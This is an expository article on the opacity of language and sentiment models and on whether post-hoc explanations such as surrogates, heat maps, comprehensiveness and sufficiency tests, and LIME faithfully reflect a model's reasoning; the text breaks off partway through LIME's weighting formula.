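# Black-box language models and the requirement that explanations be faithful

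## Why sentiment and language models are hard to understand

In machine learning, a black box is a model whose path from input to output people cannot follow. Most current systems for handling text are black boxes, including large language models, the neural networks that chatbots use to generate text one word or word fragment at a time. People still want reasons for what these systems output, so researchers have devised many ways of producing an explanation after the fact. Such an explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, but an unfaithful explanation can still look sensible.

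Sentiment analysis is a convenient place to study the problem. The task is to decide whether a text expresses a positive, negative or neutral opinion, and any reader can usually check the answer. Thogesan, Nugaliyadde and Wong (2025), in *Integration of Explainable AI Techniques with Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, point out that companies use sentiment analysis to guide strategy and that healthcare providers increasingly use it to assess patients' feedback and emotional states, where an unexplained error could affect someone's care.

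### One review, two models

An older kind of sentiment classifier uses logistic regression on word counts, and its arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. In training, the model learns a weight for every word in its vocabulary, roughly speaking positive if the word suggests a favourable review and negative if it suggests a hostile one. To classify a review, the model adds the weights of the review's words to a constant, then converts the total z into a probability that the review is positive, using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the constant is 0.1 and the weights are 2.0 for "great", −0.7 for "not", −0.1 for "movie" and 0 for "a". The review "Not a great movie" then has a total of 1.3 and a probability of 0.79, so the model labels it positive.

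The prediction is wrong, but the reason is easy to see. The weight of "great" far exceeds the weight of "not", and a model that only counts words cannot represent that one modifies the other. Without "great", the total falls to −0.7 and the probability to 0.33, which anyone can work out without running the model. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews*, a survey by Gosai, De and colleagues (2026), uses the same phrase to illustrate the limits of counting. Developers often add pairs of neighbouring words to the vocabulary to reduce such errors, but here "a" separates "not" from "great".

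A neural network instead replaces each word of the review with a long list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies and adds them using parameters set in training. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the layers also mix information between positions in the text, so the numbers for "great" come to depend on the "not" two words earlier. A last step turns the result into a score for each label. This mixing allows the network to classify the review correctly, but it also makes the network unreadable. The only parameters specific to "great" are the numbers in its starting list, and no single one of those means "favourable". All the later parameters are used for every word in every text.

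The scale of language models is hard to picture. Gemma-2-9B, one of the models examined in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), has 9 billion parameters in 42 layers and is small by current standards. Google DeepMind has not disclosed exactly what text it trained the model on.

Word-counting and neural classifiers are both still in use. Developers can fine-tune a neural network, which means training it further on labelled examples, or ask a large language model for the label. *NEPSEE* (Baral, Nepal and Basnet, 2026) compared all three approaches on sentences from the tweets of Nepali politicians and journalists. It used macro-F1, an average over the labels that balances missed cases against false alarms and reaches 1 for a perfect classifier. The best word-counting model scored 0.766, the best fine-tuned network 0.877, and Claude Opus 5.5, with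 no training examples, 0.896. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, but when the task was to grade sentiment on five points instead of three, Claude scored at least 0.10 higher than every fine-tuned network. In *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026), a comparison on Turkish text, however, fine-tuned networks did better than prompted language models.

People who prompt a language model to classify text usually ask only for the label. Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026), in *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro one product review at a time with the instruction to "respond with a single word only". *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) likewise includes a prompt for Gemma 4 31B to answer without any reasoning. A user could also ask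 for reasons, but those would be more generated text, which may or may not match the computation behind the label.

### What makes a model a black box

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Gemma is a black box only because of its complexity, since its parameters are free to download but nobody can follow them. Claude and GPT are both too complicated and proprietary. If a company sold the little word counter above but kept its weights secret, that would be a black box too, but publishing a short table of the weights would make it understandable. Publishing Gemma's parameters does much less to make it understandable. *How the machine thinks*, an article on opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, adds technical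 illiteracy as a third source of opacity, after secrecy and complexity. A statistician may be able to read a model that the person it affects cannot.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three meanings of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could use the input and parameters to work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure, for instance if they can prove that training will settle on a unique solution.

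Gemma meets none of these criteria. A person doing one multiplication a second would need nearly three centuries to process a single word with it. The word counter has algorithmic transparency, but it meets the other criteria less well than it seems to. A realistic vocabulary has tens of thousands of words, and nobody can hold that many weights in mind at once, even though any one review uses only a few of them. The meaning of each weight also depends on what else the model includes. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and immune deficiency. The weight on "great" would likewise shift if the developer added or removed related words. Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. That seems right as a general claim, but someone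 trying to understand the label on one short review would still have far less to examine with the word counter, which uses four numbers, than with Gemma, which uses 9 billion.

### Why opacity gets in the way

Choudhary, Chatterjee and Saha (2022), in *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models*, collect the usual reasons for wanting to see inside a language model: reliability, ethics, accountability and the ability to ask "why?" and "what if?". Put in order, they make a single argument:

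1. The user of an opaque classifier receives a label and cannot say which words in the text produced it.
2. Without knowing that, the user cannot say why the text got this label, or what label a slightly different text would have got.
3. Without answers to such questions, the user cannot tell whether the model follows a sound rule or an accidental pattern in its training data.
4. A user who cannot tell these apart cannot predict where the model will fail, or say who is responsible when it does.

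The claim about "what if" is too strong, because anyone with access to a model can delete "not" from a review and run the model again. But each run tests only one change to one text, and a twenty-word review has more than a million versions with some words deleted. The word counter's weights show the effects of all these deletions at once.

Explaining why a model produced a particular output is harder still, even with access to its parameters. Drawing on philosophy and cognitive science, *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues that a good answer to a why-question must be contrastive and selective, giving the few factors that explain why this outcome occurred instead of another. Someone who asks why a review was classified as negative rather than positive wants to know which two or three words made the difference. A list of nine billion parameters would describe the computation completely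 but would not answer that question.

The standard example of a model learning an accidental pattern comes from image recognition. Choudhary and colleagues describe a classifier for telling huskies from wolves that had learned to rely on the snow in the pictures instead of the animals. Models can learn such patterns from text too. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filtered a collection of restaurant reviews so that every review mentioning the ambiance was positive and every other review was negative. A model trained on about four thousand of these reviews learned to output "positive" whenever ambiance came up. The researchers knew to look for this pattern because they had planted it, but a developer who scrapes reviews from the web would not know which patterns to look for.

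The study by Rajiv and colleagues shows how this affects the prediction of failures. On French product reviews, all three language models labelled 99.2% of the negative reviews correctly but only 91.6% to 94.4% of the positive ones. The researchers read through the errors and found that between 67% and 79% of the misjudged positive reviews contained words such as "mais" (but) or "malheureusement" (unfortunately). They inferred that the models give too much weight to explicitly negative words. This is a reasonable guess, but testing it would require knowing how many reviews with such words the models labelled correctly, and the researchers examined only the errors. A firm that relied on one of these models would undercount its satisfied French customers by some 5 to 8 percentage points. Because nobody has established the cause, the firm could not tell whether the fault lies with the training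 data, the developer or its own one-line prompt.

### Whether accuracy is enough

A practical person may reply that none of this matters so long as the labels are right. Lipton puts the point fairly: if trusting a model just means being confident that it will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy, and interpretability has nothing to add. Sentiment models are certainly accurate. Gosai and colleagues trace the scores on standard movie-review benchmarks from about 82% for early word counting to 97–98% for large language models. Human judgement is opaque as well, since the process by which people decide may differ from the one by which they explain, and we rely on it anyway. There is even a cost on the other side. A hospital that insists on a model its doctors can follow may end up with one that helps fewer patients. (Rudin disputes that readability generally costs accuracy,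 though mainly for structured data such as criminal records, and less so for raw text or images.)

The problem with this reply is how developers make test sets. Usually they set aside a random part of the data they have collected. Any accidental patterns in the training data then also appear in the test data, so a model that relies on them scores well. Lipton describes a model for predicting death from pneumonia that assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. The prediction would therefore have scored well on a test set drawn from those records, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withheld the care that had lowered these patients' risk.

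In language inference, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first supports the second, contradicts it, or does neither. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small network scored 89.4% on this task, where guessing would score 33.3%. The same kind of network, trained on the second sentence alone, still scored 61.6%. The task is impossible without the first sentence, so that score must come from regularities in how people had written the second sentences. The two networks were trained separately, so this does not prove that the full classifier relied on the same regularities, but its high score is compatible with relying on them heavily.

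Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tried to close that gap in *UNMASK*. They used a language model to remove a suspicious surface pattern from texts without changing the meaning, then measured how far a classifier's prediction moved. On language inference, the network BERT relied on nine of ten suspicious patterns, while RoBERTa, a close relative trained on the same examples, relied on only six. On sentiment, they could test 13 word patterns across two collections of movie reviews, and removing them left BERT's predictions almost unchanged. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, since words like "great" go with positive reviews because they express the opinion the task is about. The sentiment result rests on one network and one training run, and the method only finds patterns that can be written as a simple true-or-false test. Still, the result suggests that sentiment classifiers may be sounder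 than the husky example implies. It doesn't support the argument from accuracy, though, because Ravuru and Srivastava had to alter the inputs to find it.

Accuracy is probably enough for someone who tallies thousands of reviews similar to those in the test set and never has to defend an individual label. Someone who applies the model to a new kind of text, or who must explain a decision to a customer or patient, needs more than accuracy.

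### Explaining one model with another

One response is to use an inherently interpretable model, whose designers restrict its form so that people can read its reasoning directly. The more common response is to keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after training for a model that was not designed to be readable. This is attractive because, as Lipton notes, it sacrifices no accuracy. Post-hoc explanations can be highlighted words, written justifications or similar past cases, but Rudin says "explanation" most often refers to a separate model, or surrogate, meant to replicate most of the black box's behaviour.

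To build a surrogate, an analyst runs the black box on a set of texts, then trains a simple model, such as a word counter, to reproduce its outputs. The surrogate should match the black box's labels even when they are wrong, so if the black box labels a sarcastic review positive, the surrogate should too. The analyst then treats the surrogate's weights as an explanation of the black box. A surrogate may cover every possible input or only variations on a single review. Covering only the variations is easier because a simple function can approximate a complicated one over a small range of inputs, but *Explaining Explanations in AI* warns that such approximations tend to be reliable locally and misleading about the model as a whole.

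People can judge an explanation of a model in several ways, which are easy to confuse. Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the model it explains. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is faithful.

An explanation can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. In *On the Evaluation of the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Sentiment Analysis Explanations*, El Zini, Mansour and colleagues (2022) applied three explanation methods to eight sentiment models. Each method picked out the words that supposedly drove a label. The researchers tested faithfulness by feeding the models only those words and measuring their accuracy. LIME, which fits a local surrogate, did best on this test. Anchors, which searches for if-then rules,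 did worst on it for nearly every model but was best at matching the words that human readers had marked. The test is a rough measure of faithfulness. BERT's accuracy rose from about 90% to nearly 93% on LIME's words alone, which shows that the words carry sentiment but is weaker evidence of how BERT had used them in the full sentence.

Fidelity and faithfulness are harder to distinguish, because agreement with a model looks so much like evidence of how it works. In the filtered restaurant reviews, every review that mentions the ambiance is positive and every other review is negative. A classifier could label them all correctly by weighing the opinions expressed and ignoring ambiance. A surrogate could then match the classifier on every review with a single rule that labels a review positive if it mentions the ambiance and negative otherwise. The surrogate is simple and has perfect fidelity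 on these reviews, but it is a false account of how the classifier works. It is therefore an open question when a good copy of a model is also a good explanation of it, and more agreement on these reviews would not answer it.

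## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

A surrogate can copy a classifier's labels perfectly and still misdescribe how the classifier works, so faithfulness must require more than matching labels. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found no agreed definition of faithfulness in research on natural language processing (NLP). Different papers tested different properties, mostly without naming them, and some treated explanations as accurate because people found them convincing.

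### Useful explanations that are false

Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility by imagining an explanation system that produces a heat map of each text, shading the words that supposedly had the most influence on a classifier's label. The system shades random content words, such as nouns and adjectives, when the classifier is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users accept the labels that come with sensible-looking maps, distrust the others, and make better decisions as a result. But every map gives a false account of how the classifier produced its label, because the system picks what to shade at random.

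Building this exact system would require knowing the right answers in advance, but a milder version could arise by accident. Suppose a classifier does badly on garbled text, and the words shaded in that text also look garbled. Users would learn to distrust the classifier when the shaded words look garbled, even if those words had not affected its output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that when explanations improve people's decisions, this shows only that plausible explanations tend to accompany correct outputs.

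*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) uses two extreme cases to show that faithfulness differs from plausibility. A printout of all a model's parameters would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody, while a system that asked users for their own reasons and repeated them back would be perfectly plausible but unrelated to the model. The paper also points out that an odd-looking explanation is ambiguous. If a heat map shades "the" and "a" in a film review, a reader cannot tell from the map whether it is wrong or the classifier really relies on those words because of some accident in its training data.

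An explanation is most dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Since nobody can observe a "reasoning process" directly, researchers test for properties that they think a faithful explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to three assumptions and leave others to decide whether those assumptions are true.

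The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It follows that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions, and that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from those of the model it explains. The second corollary is the basis for measuring a surrogate's fidelity, which is lower the more often the surrogate disagrees with the black box.

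The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs that have similar outputs. Suppose a classifier labels both "Not a great movie" and "Not a great film" negative with the same probability. If a method highlights "not" in the first and "film" in the second, the assumption implies that something is wrong with the method. One such pair is enough to disprove faithfulness in the strict sense, but proving it could require checking every possible input.

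The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently. It implies that a heat map can be faithful under certain circumstances. The assumption holds exactly for a model that adds up word weights, since deleting "great" from a film review lowers the total by the same amount whatever else the review contains. It also suggests that a heat map can be disproved by erasing the most heavily shaded words and finding that the output doesn't change. But this test depends on the words contributing independently. In "a great, wonderful film", either adjective might be enough for a positive label, so erasing "great" could change nothing even though the classifier had used it.

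### Equal outputs, different reasoning

The "if and only if" in the model assumption combines two claims, only one of which is sound. Two models that reason in the same way will make the same predictions, at least if their outputs don't depend on chance, so a surrogate that gives a different label from the black box cannot be reasoning in the same way. The converse, that models with the same predictions must reason in the same way, is false. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with sorting algorithms, which can produce the same output through different steps.

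Bubble sort and counting sort give the same output for every list of whole numbers. Given the list 3, 1, 2, 1, bubble sort compares neighbouring numbers, swaps them if the left one is larger, and repeats this until no swaps are needed. Counting sort tallies two 1s, one 2 and one 3, then writes out 1, 1, 2, 3 without comparing any two entries with each other. The explanation "3 ended up last because it was larger than each number it was compared with" is therefore true of bubble sort but false of counting sort.

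The two sorting programs are a stronger counterexample than the surrogate that labelled restaurant reviews by whether they mentioned the ambiance. A new review that praised the ambiance but condemned everything else could have revealed the surrogate's error, whereas the two programs give the same output for every list of numbers. Agreement with a model, even on every possible input, is therefore at most a necessary condition for faithfulness. The first corollary also fails, because a method could correctly explain the two programs differently.

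*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as accuracy about a model's behaviour on a given input, and considers tests that observe the model only through its scores. Two sorting programs that return the same output are interchangeable for someone who only wants to know what that output will be. But a programmer who wants to know why one of them ran out of memory on a list containing the number ten billion needs to know whether it keeps a tally for every possible value. Similarly, a developer who wants to repair a classifier needs to know what happens inside it.

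The prediction assumption has a similar weakness. Lyu and colleagues imagine two nearly identical photographs of cats, where a model could recognise one cat by its body and the other by its ears. If explanations differ between similar inputs, they may be unfaithful, or the model may have used a different method for each input. Lyu and colleagues therefore advise against measuring faithfulness by how stable explanations are across similar inputs, though they think such stability may help people understand explanations.

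### Removing words and keeping words

The most common tests of heat maps and highlighted words come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to the label it chose for text x, and let r be the words that the explanation picks out. The two measures are:

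comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the picked words are removed, so a high value suggests that the model relied on them. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, so a low value is better. A negative value means that the probability rose after words were removed.

Suppose a neural classifier labels "Not a great movie" negative with probability 0.92. One explanation picks out "not", and another picks out "not" and "great". With invented probabilities for the shortened texts, the scores are:

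| Words picked out | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.05 ("a great movie") | 0.87 | 0.60 ("not") | 0.32 |
| not, great | 0.50 ("a movie") | 0.42 | 0.95 ("not great") | −0.03 |

"Not" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, because removing it turns the review into praise, but "not great" is better by sufficiency, because those two words express the whole complaint. Adding "great" to the explanation halves its comprehensiveness, even though the word is relevant. That could not happen if each word independently pushed the prediction towards the negative label by a fixed amount.

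Many methods give every word a score instead of picking out a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues remove or keep the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They compared several methods on one network that classified film reviews with an F1 score of 0.97. LIME, which fits a local surrogate, had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093. A gradient method, which scores each word by how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers representing that word, did slightly worse on both, with 0.142 and 0.112. Random scores gave 0.058 and 0.330. But the gradient method agreed better than LIME with the words that people had marked, so someone choosing between the two by how sensible their highlights looked would have picked the gradient method.

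### The trouble with cut-up text

Both formulas require the model's output for a text with some of its words removed. If a classifier was trained on complete reviews, its training data may not include any review that reads only "not". Such a text is out of distribution, meaning it is unlike the model's training data.

The usual complaint about removing words from a text is that nobody can tell whether the probability fell because the model lost information or because the remaining fragment was strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this unconvincing. They argue that, for a single trained model, removing the words clearly caused the fall. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and it learned nothing about fragments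 from that data. Its output for a fragment therefore depends heavily on accidents, such as the random values of its parameters before training.

In one example, BERT learns to label single words from a sentiment dictionary. An analyst measures each word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder that stands for a missing word. Every measurement therefore depends on BERT's output when the placeholder is the whole input, which never happened in training. Suppose BERT labels "superb" positive with probability 0.97 and happens to give the placeholder 0.90. The importance of "superb" is then 0.07. If another training run gives the placeholder 0.20, the importance is 0.77, although BERT's output for "superb" has not changed.

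As a remedy, Hase and colleagues add a copy of every training example to the training data, with a random 50% to 95% of the words replaced and the label unchanged. This made models much more robust to missing words and lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. The model has to be trained this way from the start, so an outsider cannot use the method to explain a finished model.

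Lyu and colleagues describe another remedy, which is to remove the supposedly important parts from all the training and test data, train a new model, and measure how far its accuracy falls. Image classifiers retrained this way were still fairly accurate with 90% of each picture removed. So the large drops that researchers saw without retraining may have occurred partly because the damaged pictures were unlike those the models had been trained on. But retraining produces a different model from the one being explained.

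Even without this problem, the two measures would be doubtful as a definition of faithfulness. Under that definition, the most faithful explanation would be whichever words scored best in a computer search. Hase and colleagues tried such searches, and their best one beat the next-best method by up to 17 points on comprehensiveness. Lyu and colleagues object that such a test treats one explanation method, deleting words and watching the output, as the truth and judges all the others against it.

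### Tests that rank explanations differently

The conflict in the table extends beyond the word "not". Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity, can each rank the same explanations differently. Infidelity treats an explanation's scores as predictions of how much the output will change when parts of the input change, and measures the squared error of those predictions.

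The proof uses an imaginary model with four input features and a score of 20. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, and an explanation that lists these numbers has a perfect infidelity of zero. Its top two features are the first and second, and removing both lowers the score by 14. Removing either the third or the fourth alone has little effect because the other makes up for it, but removing both lowers the score by 19. An explanation that ranks those two highest therefore scores best on comprehensiveness. To score best on sufficiency, an explanation has to rank the second and third features highest.

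Measures of faithfulness also disagree on real models. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) applied four explanation methods to a small network's label for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". On sufficiency, LIME ranked last and a method that deletes one word at a time ranked first. Another measure removes words, starting with the most important, and records the fraction removed before the label changes. On that measure, LIME ranked first and the one-word deletion method ranked last.

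Chan and colleagues then tested which measures to trust. For each model and dataset, they built 8,000 pairs of explanations, one from a real method and one with random scores, and counted how often each measure gave the real method the better score. For BERT, this happened in 77% of pairs with comprehensiveness, 74% with sufficiency and 68% with the fraction-of-words measure. These numbers are not very reassuring, because telling a real method from random noise ought to be easy. The test also assumes that the real methods are more faithful than noise, which is likely, but the test cannot help anyone choose between two real methods.

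*On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) includes two new tests that don't delete words. One measures how little the numbers representing the important words have to change before the label changes. The other swaps words for synonyms that barely change the output and checks whether the order of importance stays the same. On BERT's labels for short film reviews, a method that blanks out one word at a time scored better than a simple gradient method on comprehensiveness (0.498 to 0.371) and sufficiency, but the gradient method did better on both new tests.

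Recent comparisons have not settled what makes an explanation faithful. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turned each explanation into a predictor and measured how well it matched the black box. Its ranking of four methods on the same model and data had an average correlation of only 0.43 with infidelity and 0.45 with another established measure. It also computed the best match that any explanation that adds up contributions could achieve, which helps distinguish a poor explanation from a model that no such explanation could describe. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two tests of faithfulness to written explanations of answers to commonsense questions. The tests gave different results in 48% of cases, averaged over four language models.

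Shanklin and colleagues think such conflicts are to be expected because faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of highlighted words does not. The list can mean that the label depends on those words or that those words are enough to produce it. In the invented example, the label depends on "not", and "not great" is enough to produce it, so both explanations are true if readers interpret each one correctly. On this view, anyone testing an explanation must first decide what it is for.

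The main example is the notice that American lenders must send to people they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. The official guidance suggests comparing the applicant with the average of other applicants, for instance those who scored at or just above the passing mark, but the rules do not prescribe a single method.

This account explains the conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency well, but it probably does not explain every conflict between faithfulness measures. *DocXEval* (2026), which tested explanations of models that read documents, found moderate correlations between some measures, but two did not correlate with the rest. Those two also did not reliably distinguish between explanation methods, so they may disagree with the others because they are poor measures.

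### Predicting the model from its explanation

In forward simulation, a person tries to predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, without access to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg place this test under the model assumption, because it turns an explanation that cannot make decisions into one that can. Lyu and colleagues note that researchers usually compare how accurate the predictions are with and without the explanation. Otherwise, a good score might show only that the model was easy to predict.

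Applying the test to Jacovi and Goldberg's invented heat maps reveals a serious flaw. Suppose the task has two labels and the reader can judge sentiment well. Once the reader notices that the maps shade content words when the classifier is right and punctuation when it is wrong, they could predict every output by choosing the correct label in the first case and the other label in the second, even though the maps are false by design. Researchers call this label leakage, and it can also happen unintentionally. When the task is to decide whether two sentences contradict each other, the word "not" in a written explanation is often enough to reveal the answer. Lyu and colleagues report one remedy, which is to show explanations only while the simulator is learning about the model and withhold them when it has to predict.

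Human simulators are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models instead. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that the models can score well without any explanation. They chose test texts so that the classifier under study was right on half, which meant that a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Language models given only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Adding explanations usually improved the scores only slightly, and their content seemed to matter little. For a classifier that assigned professions to biographies, one method described "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", and another with "Scholarship" and "Professor". Simulators had the same average score with both.

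Hiding the class names prevents a simulator from solving the task directly, but it brings back leakage. Poché and colleagues created a dummy explanation that revealed only which name belonged to which hidden class. It contained no information about how the classifier worked, yet it beat every real concept-based method they tested.

The test is harder when the predictions concern new situations in which general knowledge does not help. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, trained three models to play the same survival game with different preferences, such as seeking diamonds or avoiding fights. A language model read an explanation of one player's behaviour and predicted what that player would do if the situation changed in specified ways. The researchers then made those changes and ran the player. Explanations from an ordinary language model scored 0.99 for fluency,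 but only 14% of the predictions drawn from them came true. When the researchers' system checked each claim against the player before including it, the figure rose to 46%, compared with 20% for the best alternative. Some improvement was to be expected, because the system checks claims with much the same kind of experiment as the final test, but most of the predictions still failed.

Researchers also use simulation to test models' explanations of their own answers. But they judge each explanation only by the outputs it leads people to expect, so simulation has the same limit as any other test of outputs.

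### Rules for testing, and degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg propose five guidelines for evaluating explanations. Researchers should state whether they are testing faithfulness or plausibility. When testing faithfulness, they should not ask people to judge the quality of explanations, and they should not use correct labels. They should test supposedly readable models as strictly as any others. They should not treat users' better performance as evidence of faithfulness.

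Evaluations of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need one. They can judge only whether the explanation resembles the reasons they would have given themselves. Forward simulation with human subjects does not obviously break this rule, because the subjects predict the model's outputs and their predictions are checked against what it actually produces. But Lyu and colleagues warn that in practice people find it hard to set aside their own opinion of the correct label.

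The rule about correct labels is easy to break by accident. El Zini and colleagues' test measured accuracy on the picked words alone, so an explanation scores well if it finds words that express the right sentiment. When the model is wrong, a faithful explanation should pick the words that led to the mistake, but those words would lower the explanation's score. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency avoid this problem by using the label the model chose.

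Jacovi and Goldberg wrote their guideline on readable models in reply to Rudin, who prefers models that people can read directly. They regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs evidence. Their example is attention weights, which some researchers thought were readable until experiments cast doubt on this.

Researchers can sometimes design data so that they know what a correct explanation must contain. Lyu and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers label reviews at random, then change every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A model can beat chance on this data only by using the articles, so an explanation method that highlights "superb" has failed. This test comes closer than the others to checking the model's reasoning itself, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of which explanation looks better. However, a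 method that finds such an obvious signal may still fail on the subtler patterns that models learn from ordinary text.

None of these tests can certify that a method is faithful in every case, and Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers should stop asking for this. An explanation loses information by simplifying a model, so it will not match what the model does on some inputs. A determined search will find a counterexample, so another paper showing that a method is unfaithful adds little. Jacovi and Goldberg call instead for ways to measure degrees of faithfulness, which would let people judge when a method is faithful enough to be useful. The degree might vary by model and task, so a method could work for film reviews but not for answering questions. It might also vary by input, so people could trust a method on certain kinds of text, or on a single text, without trusting it everywhere.

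Treating faithfulness as a matter of degree seems right for methods that have to cover many inputs. A short explanation can be exactly right about one output, as it is when a word counter adds up four numbers, but it cannot describe nine billion parameters without loss. Jacovi and Goldberg do not settle how to measure the degree, however, and conflicts between tests make this difficult. An explanation that scores well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness is not "half faithful", so people would have to decide what the explanation is supposed to tell them before they could grade it meaningfully.

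### Models whose answers vary

Jacovi and Goldberg wrote in 2020, when the typical model to explain was a classifier that always gave the same output for the same text. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that the three assumptions fit badly with large language models, especially when the models explain their own answers. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so even "the same predictions" no longer has a clear meaning. Removing a comma can change the answer, so prompts that look alike to a person may not be alike for the model. A language model may also still report a sentiment after someone has deleted every word that expressed one, apparently relying on what it learned in training instead of the text.

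A model can give different answers to the same prompt, which is a good reason not to draw conclusions from a single run, as Herrewijnen and colleagues also recommend. Tests of comprehensiveness and sufficiency are still possible because they compare probabilities, which an analyst can estimate by repeating the prompt. Suppose a model labels a review negative in 14 of 20 runs, and in 5 of 20 after the analyst deletes the words the explanation picked out. The estimated comprehensiveness is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, with a margin of error of nearly 0.3 either way. Cutting that margin to 0.1 for this one explanation would take about 150 runs of each version of the review.

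The point about commas is a reason not to judge similarity by eye. Yin and colleagues' synonym test partly addresses this by using only pairs of texts for which the model's scores are close. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that the result of deleting the sentiment words can itself be evidence of unfaithfulness. If an explanation attributes a label to certain words and the model gives the same label without them, the explanation is probably wrong, unless the remaining words could have produced that label. But if the model is drawing on its training instead, no choice of highlighted words would be a faithful explanation.

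## How LIME explains one review with a linear surrogate

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is probably the best-known method of explaining a black box with a surrogate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited it by January 2025. LIME fits a new surrogate to each review, which only has to agree with the classifier on altered versions of that review. It uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier that returns probabilities, including closed ones.

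### From a review to a list of coefficients

A neural classifier's lists of numbers would mean nothing to a user, so LIME describes each altered review by which of the original words it still contains. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard program does:

1. It lists the distinct words in the review. If there are d of them, the full review becomes a row of d ones, and a deleted word turns its one into a zero.
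2. It makes altered copies, 5,000 by default. For each copy it picks a random number from 1 to d and deletes that many words, also at random. If the review uses "good" ten times, deleting "good" removes all ten.
3. It runs the black box on every copy and records the probability of the label.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the fewer words the copy has lost.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the ones and zeros. Errors on heavily weighted copies count for more.
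6. It shows the user the words with the largest coefficients, positive or negative.

In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box and x is the review. The first part is the weighted error,

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies. Each copy appears as a text, z, and as a row of ones and zeros, z′, and has weight π_x(z). The second part, Ω(g), penalizes complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if the surrogate uses at most K words and to infinity otherwise, which limits the explanation to K words. Searching every set of K words would take too long, so their program first picks K words with a quick approximate method and then fits the coefficients.

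The weight is

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

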